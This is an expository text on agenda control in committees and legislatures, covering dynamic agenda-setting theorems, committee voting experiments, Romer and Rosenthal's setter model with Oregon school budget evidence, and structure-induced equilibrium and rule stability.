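Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, proved that a chair who cannot commit to an agenda in advance can still get their favourite policy, or something as close to it as they like. In their model, the chair picks each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote, the members are far-sighted, and everyone knows how many rounds there will be. The result requires enough rounds and a certain condition on preferences.

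Their main example can be applied to the town council that had to choose between a pool, a library and a theatre, with a car park as a fourth option. Voter 1 ranks the car park second, just below the pool, voter 2 ranks it last, and voter 3 ranks it third, between the pool and the library. All three prefer the pool to the car park. The pool is the current plan, and a mayor with no vote makes all the proposals. The mayor likes the car park best, then the library, then the theatre, and the pool least.

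The table shows where the council ends up from each plan, depending on how many rounds remain.

| Current plan | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Theatre | Library | Car park |
| Theatre | Library | Car park | Car park |
| Library | Car park | Car park | Car park |

With one round left, the mayor proposes their favourite of the options that would pass. That is the theatre if the current plan is the pool, the library if the current plan is the theatre, and the car park if the current plan is the library. The other columns are worked out from this one.

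With three rounds left, the mayor proposes replacing the pool with the theatre. If the council agrees, it will enter the last two rounds with the theatre and end with the car park. If it refuses, it will enter them with the pool and end with the library. Voters 1 and 3 prefer the car park to the library, so they vote for the theatre. The council eventually builds the car park, although every member prefers the pool it started with.

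A fixed agenda could not have done this, because the pool covers the car park. If the mayor had announced the theatre, the library and the car park in that order, the council would have stopped at the theatre. Members could safely have turned down the library, knowing that the only proposal left, the car park, would lose to the theatre. When the mayor is free to choose, members cannot keep the theatre by turning down the library, because the mayor will propose the library again in the last round.

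The condition on preferences is that for every policy except the chair's favourite, there is another that both the chair and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues call a choice with this property manipulable. If the condition fails, the chair cannot get their favourite from some starting points, however many rounds there are.

With two issues, the condition sometimes holds. It holds when B chairs the budget committee, because at any policy other than (6,0), B can propose a change that B and either A or C would prefer. Starting from (2,2), B can get about (2.8,0) with one round, (4.7,1.4) with two, (4.9,0) with three and (5.5,0.6) with four. With enough rounds, B can get as close to (6,0) as B wants.

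With two issues, it always fails if the chair's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the members' ideal points. One example is a nonvoting chair whose ideal point is (9.7,9.7). Starting from (2,2), this chair can get just short of (4,4) with the votes of B and C. After that, nothing the chair prefers would win a majority, and extra rounds do not help.

This chair would do better with a binding agenda of (7.5,4.1) followed by (2,−1.9), because B and C would accept the first proposal to avoid the second. Without the commitment, the threat is not credible. If the members kept (2,2), the chair would not want to propose (2,−1.9) in the last round and would offer something near (4,4) instead.

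Adding a third issue changes where the chair can get stuck. Suppose the committee also settles the library's opening hours, on which the members and the chair disagree. The chair and two members run out of changes that all three prefer only when the policy lies in the triangle formed by their ideal points. For the chair to be stuck, the policy must therefore lie in all three triangles that join the chair to a pair of members. Those triangles can overlap when there are two issues, but with three issues the four ideal points normally form a pyramid, and the triangles are three of its faces, which meet only at the chair's own ideal point.

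Ali and colleagues prove this for any odd number of voters and three or more issues, except in exact coincidences such as four ideal points lying in one plane. The result holds even if the members nearly agree with each other and the chair wants something far from what they want, a situation in which a small yolk would constrain a chair with a fixed agenda. A chair who faces a one- or two-issue decision therefore has a reason to bundle it with another issue, even one on which the present policy already suits the chair.

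The condition is also met if the chair can attach payments to a policy, and three rounds are then enough under simple majority rule. In each round the chair can take the share of some members and use a little of it to buy the votes of the rest.

The theorem assumes that only the chair makes proposals, that the chair knows exactly what everyone wants, and that there is a last round everyone can foresee. On ordinary policy issues without payments, the number of rounds needed can also be large. Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann, among others, have studied a chair who can always make another proposal, and Ali and colleagues apply that model to their example. In that model, the council stops at the theatre. Its members refuse to replace it with the library because the mayor could then go on to the car park. A chair therefore has reason to set a deadline if there isn't one.

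Later work has begun to relax some of these assumptions. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) considers a setter who can revise rejected proposals but does not know what the voters want. It covers only a single issue, with no fixed last round, and leaves to future work the harder case in which members with private information can also make proposals. *No Way Out* (2025) considers committee members whose assessments of the policies change during the process, and who can be anything from fully rational to completely naive.

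### What committees do in the laboratory

Experimenters have mostly tested a different situation, in which anyone on the committee may make a proposal. These studies are modelled on *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), by Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott, which Palfrey describes in *Experiments in Political Economy* (2014). Sixty-five committees of five people each chose a point on a grid drawn on a blackboard. The experimenters assigned each member an ideal point and paid them more the closer the committee's choice was to it, so the experimenters knew everyone's preferences. Discussion began from a point that would have earned every member little. Any member could propose another point, the committee voted on it, and this continued until a majority voted to adjourn.

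The preferences came in three arrangements, two with a core and one without. Few committees chose the core exactly (7 of 40 in the first arrangement and 3 of 10 in the second), but the rest tended to choose points near it. In the second arrangement, the core was at (61,69) and the average outcome was (60,72). Of the 16 hypotheses that Fiorina and Plott compared, the core predicted the outcomes best.

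The third arrangement was the first with the central member's ideal point moved a short way, which destroyed the core. The outcomes still clustered in much the same way as before, though they should have scattered if an empty core meant that anything could happen. Their variance was less than half that of the committees in the first arrangement that played for low stakes.

This result is to be expected, since a small shift in one ideal point produces a small yolk. The small yolk also made the experiment a fairly undemanding test. It showed that instability does not suddenly appear when a core disappears, but it is much weaker evidence about a group as divided as A, B and C.

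The uncovered set predicts well across a wider range of cases. Grofman and Godfrey (2014), in *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making*, report that William Bianco and colleagues reanalysed nearly a dozen of the classic experiments in 2006 and found about 90 per cent of the outcomes inside it. A rival account, on which committees settle on policies that few others can beat, fits the same data equally well. Palfrey is less impressed by the uncovered set because, in many cases without a core, it includes a large part of the policies that a sensible committee might consider, so finding an outcome inside it is not very informative.

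Other results suggest that geometry is only part of the explanation. Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller set up three-person committees in which the core differed from an outcome that gave everyone a reasonable payoff. Eight of the ten committees chose the fair outcome and two chose the core. Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein proposed an explanation that does not rely on fairness: people ignore gains below some threshold. The threshold they estimated from their own experiment also accounted for earlier results, including both outcomes that Eavey and Miller observed. If they are right, McKelvey's chair may fail at the first vote, because B and C gain very little from it.

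*Experiments on the Core* (1981), by McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook, likewise concluded that whether a core exists does not by itself determine what a committee chooses. Committees also choose outcomes near the core less consistently than the early studies implied. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) reused two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements but had each committee make several decisions with the same preferences. The results drifted away from the core over the course of the sessions. Most of the classic experiments stopped after one decision, while real committees meet repeatedly.

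There is some evidence that people in these committees look ahead. Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson charged every member a fee each time a proposal passed. Where a core already existed, the outcomes became more scattered, and a few committees never left the poor starting point. One might have expected tighter clustering, because small fees make some policies stable that would otherwise lose. Palfrey takes these results as a sign that members voted against changes they liked because they feared further, costly changes. This requires less foresight than the theorems assume.

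Few of these experiments gave one person control of the agenda. Roger Kormendi and Plott came close when they let one member of a five-person committee block any proposal. In theory, the stable outcomes should then stretch from the old core to that member's ideal point, and the committees' choices fitted this prediction well.

Evidence from legislatures points the same way but is harder to interpret. Ali and colleagues cite findings that congressional committee chairs have a disproportionate influence on policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. But a chair can also decline to take up a bill, so the findings do not show that the influence comes from choosing and ordering proposals.

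## Power from the fallback and from refusing to put a question

A setter who makes one proposal on one issue can have power without the empty core and many votes that McKelvey's chair needs. On a single issue, the median voter's favourite would beat every other option, but voters who can choose only between the proposal and the fallback may never get to vote on it.

### One offer, take it or leave it

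Romer and Rosenthal had in mind a setter such as a school superintendent. If residents defeat the official's budget, the fallback takes effect. The law usually fixes the fallback, for instance at zero or at last year's spending, and the setter has no say in it. Residents vote only once, so looking ahead does not help them. When a company consults the public about its AI system, the fallback is usually the company's existing rules.

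Suppose the median voter in a school district wants to spend 5 million, the superintendent wants 12 million and the fallback is 2 million. Residents prefer whichever budget is nearer their own favourite, so they vote yes if their favourite is above the midpoint between the fallback and the proposal. A proposal of 8 million puts the midpoint at 5 million. Residents who want to spend more than that vote yes, and the median voter is indifferent, which Romer and Rosenthal count as a yes. A proposal of 9 million would move the midpoint to 5.5 million and fail.

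If the fallback q is below the median favourite m and the setter's favourite s is above m, the largest budget that can pass is 2m − q, which is as far above m as q is below it. The setter gets the smaller of s and 2m − q.

| Fallback (q) | Budget adopted, with m = 5 and s = 12 | Distance from the median favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |

The setter has more power when the fallback is worse. Each million cut from the fallback raises the budget by a million, until the budget reaches the amount the setter most wants. If the superintendent wanted only 7 million, the budget would be 7 million whether the fallback was 2 million or zero.

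A law that forbids any school tax without the voters' consent can raise school spending, even though it appears to protect taxpayers, because it sets the fallback at zero. The median voter then ends up with a budget of 10 million, which is no better for them than having no schools. If the board could levy 4 million without asking anyone, the budget would be 6 million. Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to "zero-base budgeting", a reform then before the US Congress that would have required federal programmes to justify their budgets from nothing every five years. They argued that starting from zero could strengthen the agencies the reform was meant to discipline when Congress would never allow their programmes to lapse.

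The exact formula depends on voters judging budgets by distance. Even without that assumption, lowering a fallback that is already below the median can never lower the approved budget, as long as preferences are single-peaked and the tax structure stays the same. The decisive voter is not always the median voter. In Romer and Rosenthal's example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge, the decisive voter changes several times as the bridge's condition changes. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can pass a budget that every voter would like to cut.

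### When the setter prefers silence

Now suppose the fallback is 9 million. The superintendent still wants 12, but everyone whose favourite is 5 or less prefers 9 to any larger figure, so no increase can pass. If residents can amend the proposal, somebody would propose 5, which beats every other figure, and the budget would fall by 4 million. The superintendent therefore does best by not holding a vote.

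This power is called gatekeeping, and committees in many legislatures hold it over bills. A gatekeeper who expects an open vote to produce a budget of 5 compares that with the fallback. The superintendent, who wants 12, would therefore block a vote at any fallback between 5 and 19. With a fallback of 2, the superintendent would allow a vote, since even an amended budget of 5 would be an improvement.

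Gatekeeping makes voting records hard to interpret. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026), a study of online organisations whose members vote with tokens, reviews research on shareholder votes. Management's proposals pass at very high rates, and management wins a disproportionate share of close votes. Some of that success may come from managers' influence over shareholders. But managers who hold only the votes they expect to win will also have a good record, whatever shareholders think of the company.

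### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon's school finance law made it possible to test the model. Each school district could spend a certain amount without asking the voters. This fallback was based on a 1916 figure that grew by 6 per cent a year, and a board that wanted more had to win a vote every year. In many districts the fallback was zero or too little to keep the schools open, while others had inherited a large base. If majority voting simply delivered the budget the median voter preferred, these inherited differences should not affect spending. Under Romer and Rosenthal's model, districts with a low fallback should spend more than similar districts with a high one.

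In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 districts that voted in 1971 on the coming year's budget, allowing for differences in income, the local tax cost of schooling and the number of pupils per family. They estimated that schools faced the threat of closure when the fallback was below about $211 per pupil. Boards just below that threshold proposed 14.3 per cent more than boards just above it, though given the standard error, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 25 per cent.

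The threat was credible because defeats had closed schools for several months in some districts. The votes were also close, with a typical yes share of 53.5 per cent in the first round. This is consistent with a board that asks for nearly as much as voters will accept. A board that proposed the median voter's favourite against a very low fallback would usually have won by a larger margin.

Above the threshold, a fallback 10 per cent higher went with proposals nearly 2 per cent higher, whereas the formula 2m − q implies lower ones. Ladha and colleagues had allowed for either result, because the prediction becomes ambiguous when the setter is unsure who will vote. Still, their evidence supports the threat of closure much better than it supports the exact formula.

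Voters also seem to have misjudged what rejection would bring. The fallback included state aid, which averaged $229 per pupil, but voters acted as if it did not exist. Boards could therefore spend the aid on top of the local budget that voters had approved, which raised proposals by about 30 per cent. Some residents may also have voted yes to prevent a closure that the aid would have prevented anyway. A setter's power therefore depends on what voters believe the fallback is. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, analysed an extreme case in which only the setter knows what will follow a defeat, so voters have to use the proposal as a clue to the fallback.

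Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, examined Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986 and also found that large districts used low fallbacks and implied threats of closure to get more than the median voter wanted. Their result on state aid differs from that of Ladha and colleagues, who had found that aid did not reduce local taxes. In Stevens and Mason's large districts, an extra dollar of aid replaced nearly a dollar of local property tax. The two studies cover different years, but the finding that voters overlooked the aid is less secure than the finding about closures.

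A change in the law then provided a better test. In May 1987 Oregonians approved a "safety net" that let a district whose proposal failed go on levying the previous year's amount. The vote was 56 to 44 per cent, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the change sharply limited the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Comparisons between districts leave open the possibility that places with a low 1916 base differed in some other way. That explanation is much less likely here, because the fallback changed within the same state in a single year.

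The safety net also had drawbacks. Mathis (1989) reported in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* that 48 districts had fallen into it. One of them, Josephine County, had $800,000 less than it had two years earlier. It had laid off 65 employees and temporarily stopped all its school buses. Voters may reject funding requests more often if doing so doesn't close the schools, leaving pupils with the cuts.

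In May 1989 Oregon's voters also considered a plan to give new tax bases to the 100 districts, out of 303, that had none. Those districts could then have raised their tax rates by up to 6 per cent a year without a vote. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)* records that the plan lost by 59 to 41 per cent. A fallback that grows this fast can overtake the spending level the median voter prefers, and a board that wants high spending then has no reason to hold a vote.

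### Outside Oregon

Evidence from other states suggests that some setters use their position more than others. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York school districts in 1975–76. Large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while proposals in small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted. *Private demands for public capital* (2003) found that school boards seeking loans for buildings behaved like budget maximisers who were wary of losing.

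The setter may also gain by choosing what the money is spent on. In *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025) assembled 7,511 votes on school bonds in eight states between 1995 and 2017. They estimate that voters tend to prefer more classroom space, while districts tend to prefer upgrades such as athletic facilities. Because their model assumes that districts set the agenda, the estimates show how far the two sides' preferences differ but do not test whether districts have that power.

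A setter who has to ask voters is still weaker than one who can decide alone. The economists Feld and Matsusaka compared all 26 Swiss cantons from 1980 to 1998 and estimated that a compulsory referendum on large spending projects was associated with 19 per cent less spending per person. This is compatible with the Oregon results, because voters can often do without a new project, whereas closing every school is a disaster for many of them. Swiss officials could have split big projects into parts small enough to escape a vote, but they apparently found this too burdensome to do routinely.

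### What weakens the setter

A setter who misjudges the voters can lose. Ladha and colleagues estimated that asking for $50 too much per pupil, about 5 per cent of the average request, would cut the typical yes share in the first round from 53.5 to 44.6 per cent.

Whether further votes help the voters depends on what the setter knows. If the superintendent is certain that the median voter wants 5, and the fallback is 0, residents who reject 10 today will face 10 again tomorrow. But suppose the superintendent is unsure whether the median voter wants 5 or 8. A median voter who wants 8 would accept 12 in a single vote, but will reject it if the superintendent is likely to ask for 10 after a defeat.

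*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows that when voters are patient and many medians are possible, this waiting can push the setter down until voters get roughly what they want. It also describes a way round this, called leapfrogging. The superintendent first offers slightly less than 4 million. A median voter who wants 5 accepts, but one who wants 8 refuses because 12, the next offer, is slightly nearer to 8. After a refusal, the superintendent then knows that the median voter wants 8 and can hold out for 12. If the superintendent values every extra million equally, leapfrogging beats a plain offer of 10 when the chance that the median voter wants 8 is above 75 per cent.

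Having to hold repeat votes did little to weaken the boards in Oregon. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) had analysed how a setter could exploit a series of votes, and their reasoning implied that requests would fall from one vote to the next. Of the 111 districts, 42 lost the first vote. Sixteen of these put the same budget to voters again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2 per cent. All 42 eventually passed a budget, 25 on the second vote, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. Turnout may explain why, since in a Michigan district that Daniel Rubinfeld studied, an identical budget lost and then passed when more people voted, especially women with school-age children. Peirce (2016) found similar persistence in Ohio, where about half of local bond votes between 1963 and 1987 failed but most projects eventually passed.

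Requiring more than a simple majority makes a less willing voter decisive. If that voter wants 4 million instead of 5 and the fallback is 0, the agenda setter can get 8 million approved instead of 10. Limiting spending this way does harm if the spending was worthwhile. California lowered its requirement for school bonds from two-thirds to 55 per cent in 2000, and Biasi and colleagues calculate that student achievement would have grown 19 per cent less under the old rule.

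Open amendment removes the setter's advantage on a single issue, since any resident can propose the median voter's favourite and it will win. Ballots rarely allow amendments. Garrett and McCubbins point out in *When Voters Make Laws* that people voting on a bond cannot adjust it towards what they want. Even a second option on the ballot can hurt the setter, and *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2014) starts from the prediction that a board free to offer one budget or two should offer only one.

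A rival proposer could offer 9 million against the superintendent's 10 and win, and further bidding would bring the figure down towards 5. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition would bring it all the way to 5, because organising a rival proposal is expensive. *Propose or Vote* (2025) sets out a procedure meant to create this competition. Each member chooses either to propose or to vote. If only one member proposes, that proposal is adopted automatically, which gives anyone who would dislike that outcome a reason to propose as well. If more than two members propose, a lottery picks two of them, and the members who did not propose choose between the two proposals.

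Voters can also put questions themselves where the law allows citizens' initiatives. The Initiative and Referendum Institute estimates that the initiative reduces state and local spending in American states by about 4 per cent, with more of the money spent locally. Berry (2014), in *Direct versus Representative Democracy*, doubts that research of this kind shows cause and effect, because it compares states decades after some of them adopted the initiative, and those states may differ in other ways. Getting a measure onto the ballot is costly, so not everyone can set the agenda this way, and Lupia (1992) analyses how well-organised minorities can use the procedure to become agenda setters. The other voters then choose, as before, between somebody else's proposal and the fallback.

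## Structure-induced equilibrium: stability that comes from rules

A legislature deals with far more than two issues, so its core is almost certainly empty, and a series of majority votes should be able to lead from any policy to any other. Yet legislatures pass budgets and statutes that last for years. The economist Gordon Tullock posed this puzzle in the title of a 1981 article, "Why so much stability?"

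Tullock played down the danger in 1967. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, quote and agree with his view that majority voting normally reaches a determinate and fairly satisfactory outcome. The small yolk of a large group with widely spread preferences partly supports this view, because it keeps a sequence of votes from moving policy far outwards. But it does not make the sequence stop, because some majority still prefers a change.

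Vote trading is another possible explanation for stability. In the three-member committee, B and C could promise to support 3 million for each other's budget, which would give (3,3). But A could then offer B (4,0), which A and B both prefer to (3,3), and B would have a reason to break the promise to C. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast replied to Tullock in 1981 that such bargains cannot explain stability, because legislatures have no court to enforce them. In their view, stability comes from rules that stop legislators from making most proposals. Rules also spare members from negotiating a new bargain whenever the same kind of question comes up.

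### Who may propose what

Shepsle had published the theory behind this reply in 1979. His model legislature has committees, jurisdictions and an amendment rule. Each committee may propose changes only on issues in its jurisdiction, so a parks committee cannot touch the roads budget. The amendment rule determines how the full legislature may change a committee's proposal. A germaneness rule allows only amendments on the same subject, while a closed rule allows none, so members must accept or reject the proposal as it stands.

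The amendment rule can decide the result by itself. Suppose the town had already cut 2 million from parks, and B, acting as the parks committee, proposed a new figure. Under a germaneness rule, A and C would amend it to 0, their favourite. Under a closed rule, B could exploit the low fallback, as the school superintendent could, and get almost 2 million of new money.

A policy is a structure-induced equilibrium if no proposal that the rules permit would replace it. To replace it, a proposal would have to come from a committee with jurisdiction, leave issues outside that jurisdiction unchanged, survive any permitted amendments and win a majority of the full legislature. A policy in the core is an equilibrium under any rules, since no majority prefers an alternative. But a policy outside the core can also be an equilibrium if the rules keep every proposal that would beat it from coming to a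 vote.

A structure-induced equilibrium is certain to exist under these conditions. Each jurisdiction covers a single issue, amendments must be germane, and the possible positions on each issue have an upper and a lower limit. With positions on the other issues held fixed, each member's preferences on an issue are single-peaked, and the member's favourite position does not jump when positions on the other issues change slightly. Every vote then takes place along a single line, where the median voter's favourite position beats every other.

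If no member's view of one issue depends on another, the equilibrium is the median position on each issue. Duncan Black and R. A. Newing described this in 1951. Neither the order of the issues nor the starting policy affects the result.

A committee with gatekeeping power makes more policies stable, because it will not open its subject to amendment if it expects a result it likes less than the current policy. Krehbiel's *Sophisticated Committees and Structure-Induced Equilibria in Congress* extended Shepsle's theory to committees that take other members' preferences into account in this way.

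### One committee, two stable budgets

Now suppose the three members vote as a whole legislature. Any of them may make proposals, but each proposal may change the answer to only one question. They could vote on parks and roads separately, or on the total amount of new money and then on the difference between the two budgets. The table shows each member's favourite answer to these four questions, in millions.

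| Question | A | B | C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Roads | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Parks minus roads | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 |

Separate votes on parks and roads give (0,0), A's ideal point. B and C both prefer (3,3), but nobody may propose it because it changes both budgets at once. If the three vote instead on the total and on the difference between the two budgets, they choose a total of 6 and a difference of 0, which is (3,3). A and B both prefer (4,0) to that, but they cannot propose it because it changes both the total and the difference. The same three people, using majority rule each time, reach different stable results depending on how somebody divided the question.

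Looking back in 2012, Shepsle and Weingast distinguished cycles in what majorities prefer from cycles in how they vote. The committee's preferences still cycle from (2,2) to (2,0) to (0,1) and back to (2,2). But if each proposal may change only one budget, the committee can take only the first of these steps, because the other two change both parks and roads.

Groups outside legislatures also divide questions this way. Feld and Grofman describe a university department that first decides how senior a new hire should be, then chooses between theorists and empirical researchers. If the department instead sorted the same candidates by political leaning and by whether they study big questions or applied problems, it might hire someone else. Feld and Grofman suspect that a dim awareness of this explains some of the procedural haggling at universities. They also point out that voting on one issue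 at a time makes the result look justified, because the winner beats its rivals on every issue. Members are unlikely to notice that a majority would prefer an alternative that differs on several issues at once.

### How much the division matters

Feld and Grofman worked out every result a group could reach by dividing a question along perpendicular lines. In the spatial model, parks and roads are perpendicular, and so are their total and difference, which are the same axes turned by 45 degrees. For the three-member committee, the possible results form the outline of a narrow leaf with tips at (0,0) and (3,3), so the two divisions in the table are the extreme cases. If the group has a core, every such division leads to it.

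They also proved that, with m issues, every result lies within √m yolk radii of the yolk's centre. For the committee, this limit is about 2.5 million, and (0,0) is exactly that far from the centre. The limit is much tighter than the four radii for a fixed agenda with far-sighted members.

For nine voters evenly spaced around a circle, the limit is about a quarter of the circle's radius, and for 101 voters it is about 2 per cent of the radius. How someone divides the question can therefore matter a great deal in a small committee but very little in a large, evenly spread group. The exception is again a large group made up of a few tight blocs.

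### When the equilibrium disappears

Shepsle's result depends on his assumptions. In 1992 Douglas Dion published counterexamples in which no structure-induced equilibrium exists under weaker assumptions. This can happen in the committee, for example, if a single jurisdiction covers both parks and roads, so that an amendment to either budget, or to both, counts as germane. Members can then propose any policy, and because the core is empty, a majority can overturn each one.

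This is a serious restriction, because real committees seldom handle just one issue. A transport committee decides what to spend on roads, where to build them and who pays. Dividing a hundred issues among twenty committees still leaves each with several, and a germaneness rule does not prevent cycles within a jurisdiction.

Other rules can restore stability. In *The Existence of Institutional Equilibria and the Possibility of Manipulation*, Fain considers committee chairs who can choose a straight line through the current policy and require the outcome to lie on it. He finds that an equilibrium then always exists in several kinds of institution, including those whose committees handle more than one issue.

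The case of two issues and one committee shows why. If A is the chair and policy is at (0,0), A can choose the line along which only parks spending changes, and A and C will vote to stay put. Any chair can protect his or her ideal point this way if the number of voters is odd. As a line turns through half a circle around that point, the median voter's favourite, measured along the line, starts on one side of the point and ends on the other, so at some angle it must fall exactly on the point. This kind of stability benefits the chair, whose own favourite is always one of the stable policies.

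In *Shepsle and Weingast Corpus, Including Three Unpublished Papers from 1980-1981*, Weingast recalls that people once doubted whether structure-induced equilibria existed, and says it is now settled that they do under suitable rules. Dion argued that the rules have to be fairly special, so having committees and procedures does not guarantee that a legislature will be stable.

### When one answer depends on another

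Preferences are separable if a member's ranking of the answers to one question does not depend on the answer to another. The members of the three-person committee have separable preferences about parks and roads, and also about the total and the difference. But if the chair asks about the total and about parks, their preferences are not separable, because with a fixed total every million for parks is a million less for roads.

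Sincere votes on these two questions can produce three different budgets.

| Procedure | Total | Parks | Resulting budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total first, then parks | 6 | 3 | (3,3) |
| Parks first, then total | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| Both on the same ballot | 6 | 0 | (0,6) |

If the committee first sets the total at 6 million, A wants to split it equally between parks and roads, B wants it all for parks and C wants it all for roads, so the equal split is the median. If the committee settles parks first, A and C choose zero, and A and B then see no reason for any new spending. Neither result would change if the members looked ahead.

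On a single ballot, voters cannot make one answer depend on the other. B and C vote for a total of 6 million, and A and C vote for no new park money, so all 6 million goes to roads. This is C's ideal point, but A and B would both rather have spent nothing. Feld and Grofman's limit is looser when questions overlap, as these do. For the total and parks it is about 2.6 yolk radii, and the outcome (0,6) lies exactly at that limit.

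Taking one question at a time may still produce an unstable result. Suppose the committee reaches (3,3) by fixing the total first. If it can then reopen the total with parks held at 3 million, A and B will vote to drop the road money. The committee would next move half the remaining money from parks to roads, then drop the road money again. Repeating these two votes would bring it closer to (0,0), the equilibrium for these two questions. A committee that votes on each question only once may never reach that equilibrium.

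Often the dependence lies in the projects themselves, and no rewording can remove it. Suppose a council votes separately on a bridge, a clinic and a bus depot. Each of its three members most wants a different pair of projects, and all three think paying for everything would be the worst outcome because it would put the town deep in debt. Every project is in two members' favourite pairs, so each passes 2–1, and the town pays for all three. Because the votes were separate, members could not support the clinic only on the condition that the town did not also build both of the others.

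### The objection that rules are chosen too

William Riker argued in 1980 that rules are subject to the same instability they were meant to cure. Members of a legislature choose their own rules and know that different rules lead to different policies, so they have a reason to want the rules that produce the policies they favor. If majority preferences over policies cycle, then majority preferences over rules should cycle too, and members who lose on policy can attack the rules. Rules may hold for a while, but Riker thought that over a longer period they were no more fixed than policies, and he called them "unstable constants".

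The committee example illustrates the objection. B and C prefer (3,3) to (0,0), so they would vote to replace separate votes on parks and roads with votes on the total and the difference. Other ways of dividing the decision give other results. If the committee votes on 2p + r and on p − 2r, where p is the parks figure and r the roads figure, the medians are 6 and 0, and the result is (2.4,1.2). A division that gives roads almost four times the weight of parks leads to about (0.4,1.5).

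| Budget that the division produces | Squared distance from A | Squared distance from B | Squared distance from C | Who prefers it to the budget above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | |
| (2.4,1.2) | 7.2 | 14.4 | 28.8 | A and B |
| (0.4,1.5) | 2.4 | 33.6 | 20.4 | A and C |

B and C prefer (3,3) to (0.4,1.5), which completes the cycle. A committee choosing a division by majority vote would therefore have the same trouble as one choosing a budget. Feld and Grofman found that with three voters the results of different divisions always form a cycle, and they accept that the indeterminacy returns if the group also chooses how to divide its questions.

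Fights over policy sometimes turn into fights over rules. *Explaining Institutional Change* (2014) describes the struggle for civil rights laws in the United States in the early 1960s. In the House of Representatives, an enlarged Rules Committee and several procedures for bypassing hostile committees had made it hard for a minority to block a bill. But the Senate's rules still gave any minority extraordinary power, and southern states had extra weight there, so supporters of the laws had to win the fight in the Senate.

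### Why rules last anyway

Shepsle and Weingast took Riker's objection seriously but thought it implied too much instability, since many rules last a long time. They pointed out that changing a rule often takes more than a simple majority, which makes cycles less likely. Trying to change the rules is also risky, because the people in charge may punish those who fail, whereas McKelvey's model has no penalty for making a proposal. The old rules usually stay in force until a new set defeats them, so the outcome has to be either the old rules or something that enough members prefer to them. The American constitutional convention of 1787, for instance, had to produce something that could beat the Articles of Confederation.

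These replies only partly answer Riker. A requirement that two-thirds of the members agree to a change is itself a chosen rule, and a simple majority may find a way to drop it. The last reply describes a limit on what can replace the present rules, but that limit does not stop another majority from replacing the new rules next year.

Uncertainty gives members a better reason to leave the rules alone. B and C know that voting on the total and the difference would help them on this budget, but they don't know whom it would help on later ones. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, uses this uncertainty to explain why so many attempts to weaken the filibuster failed between 1917 and 1975. The filibuster lets a minority of senators block a bill by refusing to end the debate, and senators who disliked it could imagine needing it one day.

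A change can fail even when everyone knows that most members would gain from it. Suppose a new rule will bring two of three members gains worth 1 million each and cost the third 3 million, but nobody knows who will lose. Each member expects to lose a third of a million on average, so all three may vote against a rule that two of them would have supported if they had known they would gain.

The stakes also matter. When the yolk is small, every way of dividing the question leads to nearly the same policy, and Feld and Grofman conclude that members may find it easier to tolerate an unfavourable division than to fight it. Such tolerance is less likely in a group like the three-member committee, where the choice of division moves each budget by 3 million.

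Parties can also keep rules in place. In *Legislative Leviathan*, Cox and McCubbins describe the majority party in the House of Representatives as a cartel that takes over the chamber's power to make its own rules and uses it mainly to give its members control of the agenda. On this account, the rules are stable because they serve a group strong enough to defend them. The policies they protect then tend to favour that group, and a stable result may not be the one a majority of the whole chamber likes best.

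### Rules that a majority can break

In his 1979 theory, Shepsle took the rules as given and assumed that everyone would obey them. He later saw this as a serious gap. A legislature governs itself, so no outside authority can hold it to its own rules. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, which he and Weingast published in 1987, already argued that a lasting arrangement must either give nobody a motive to break it or be enforceable within the legislature.

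His later work contains several cases in which a majority got its way by ignoring a rule. In 1890 Democrats in the House of Representatives blocked business by demanding roll calls and then refusing to answer to their names, which left the House without a quorum. Speaker Thomas Reed ordered the clerk to count them as present. No House rule allowed that, but the Republican majority supported him, and within about two weeks the House added the practice to its rules.

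The Senate did something similar in 1975. Its rules required two-thirds of the senators voting to end debate on a rules change. Supporters of a weaker filibuster moved to let a simple majority end the debate. Senator James Allen asked how the Senate could follow the terms of a motion it had not yet adopted. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, who was presiding, was willing to do so, and a majority backed him. The dispute ended in a compromise that lowered the threshold for ending most debates to three-fifths of all senators but kept two-thirds for rules changes.

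Some violations of the rules become routine. When the House and the Senate pass different versions of a bill, a joint committee negotiates a compromise that is supposed to lie between the two. Shepsle describes how committee members with ties to farming could instead agree on a subsidy higher than either chamber had approved. Any legislator may object, but a successful objection puts the whole bill at risk, so a majority often accepts the violation. An outsider who knew only the formal rule would therefore expect a lower subsidy than the one Congress actually produces.

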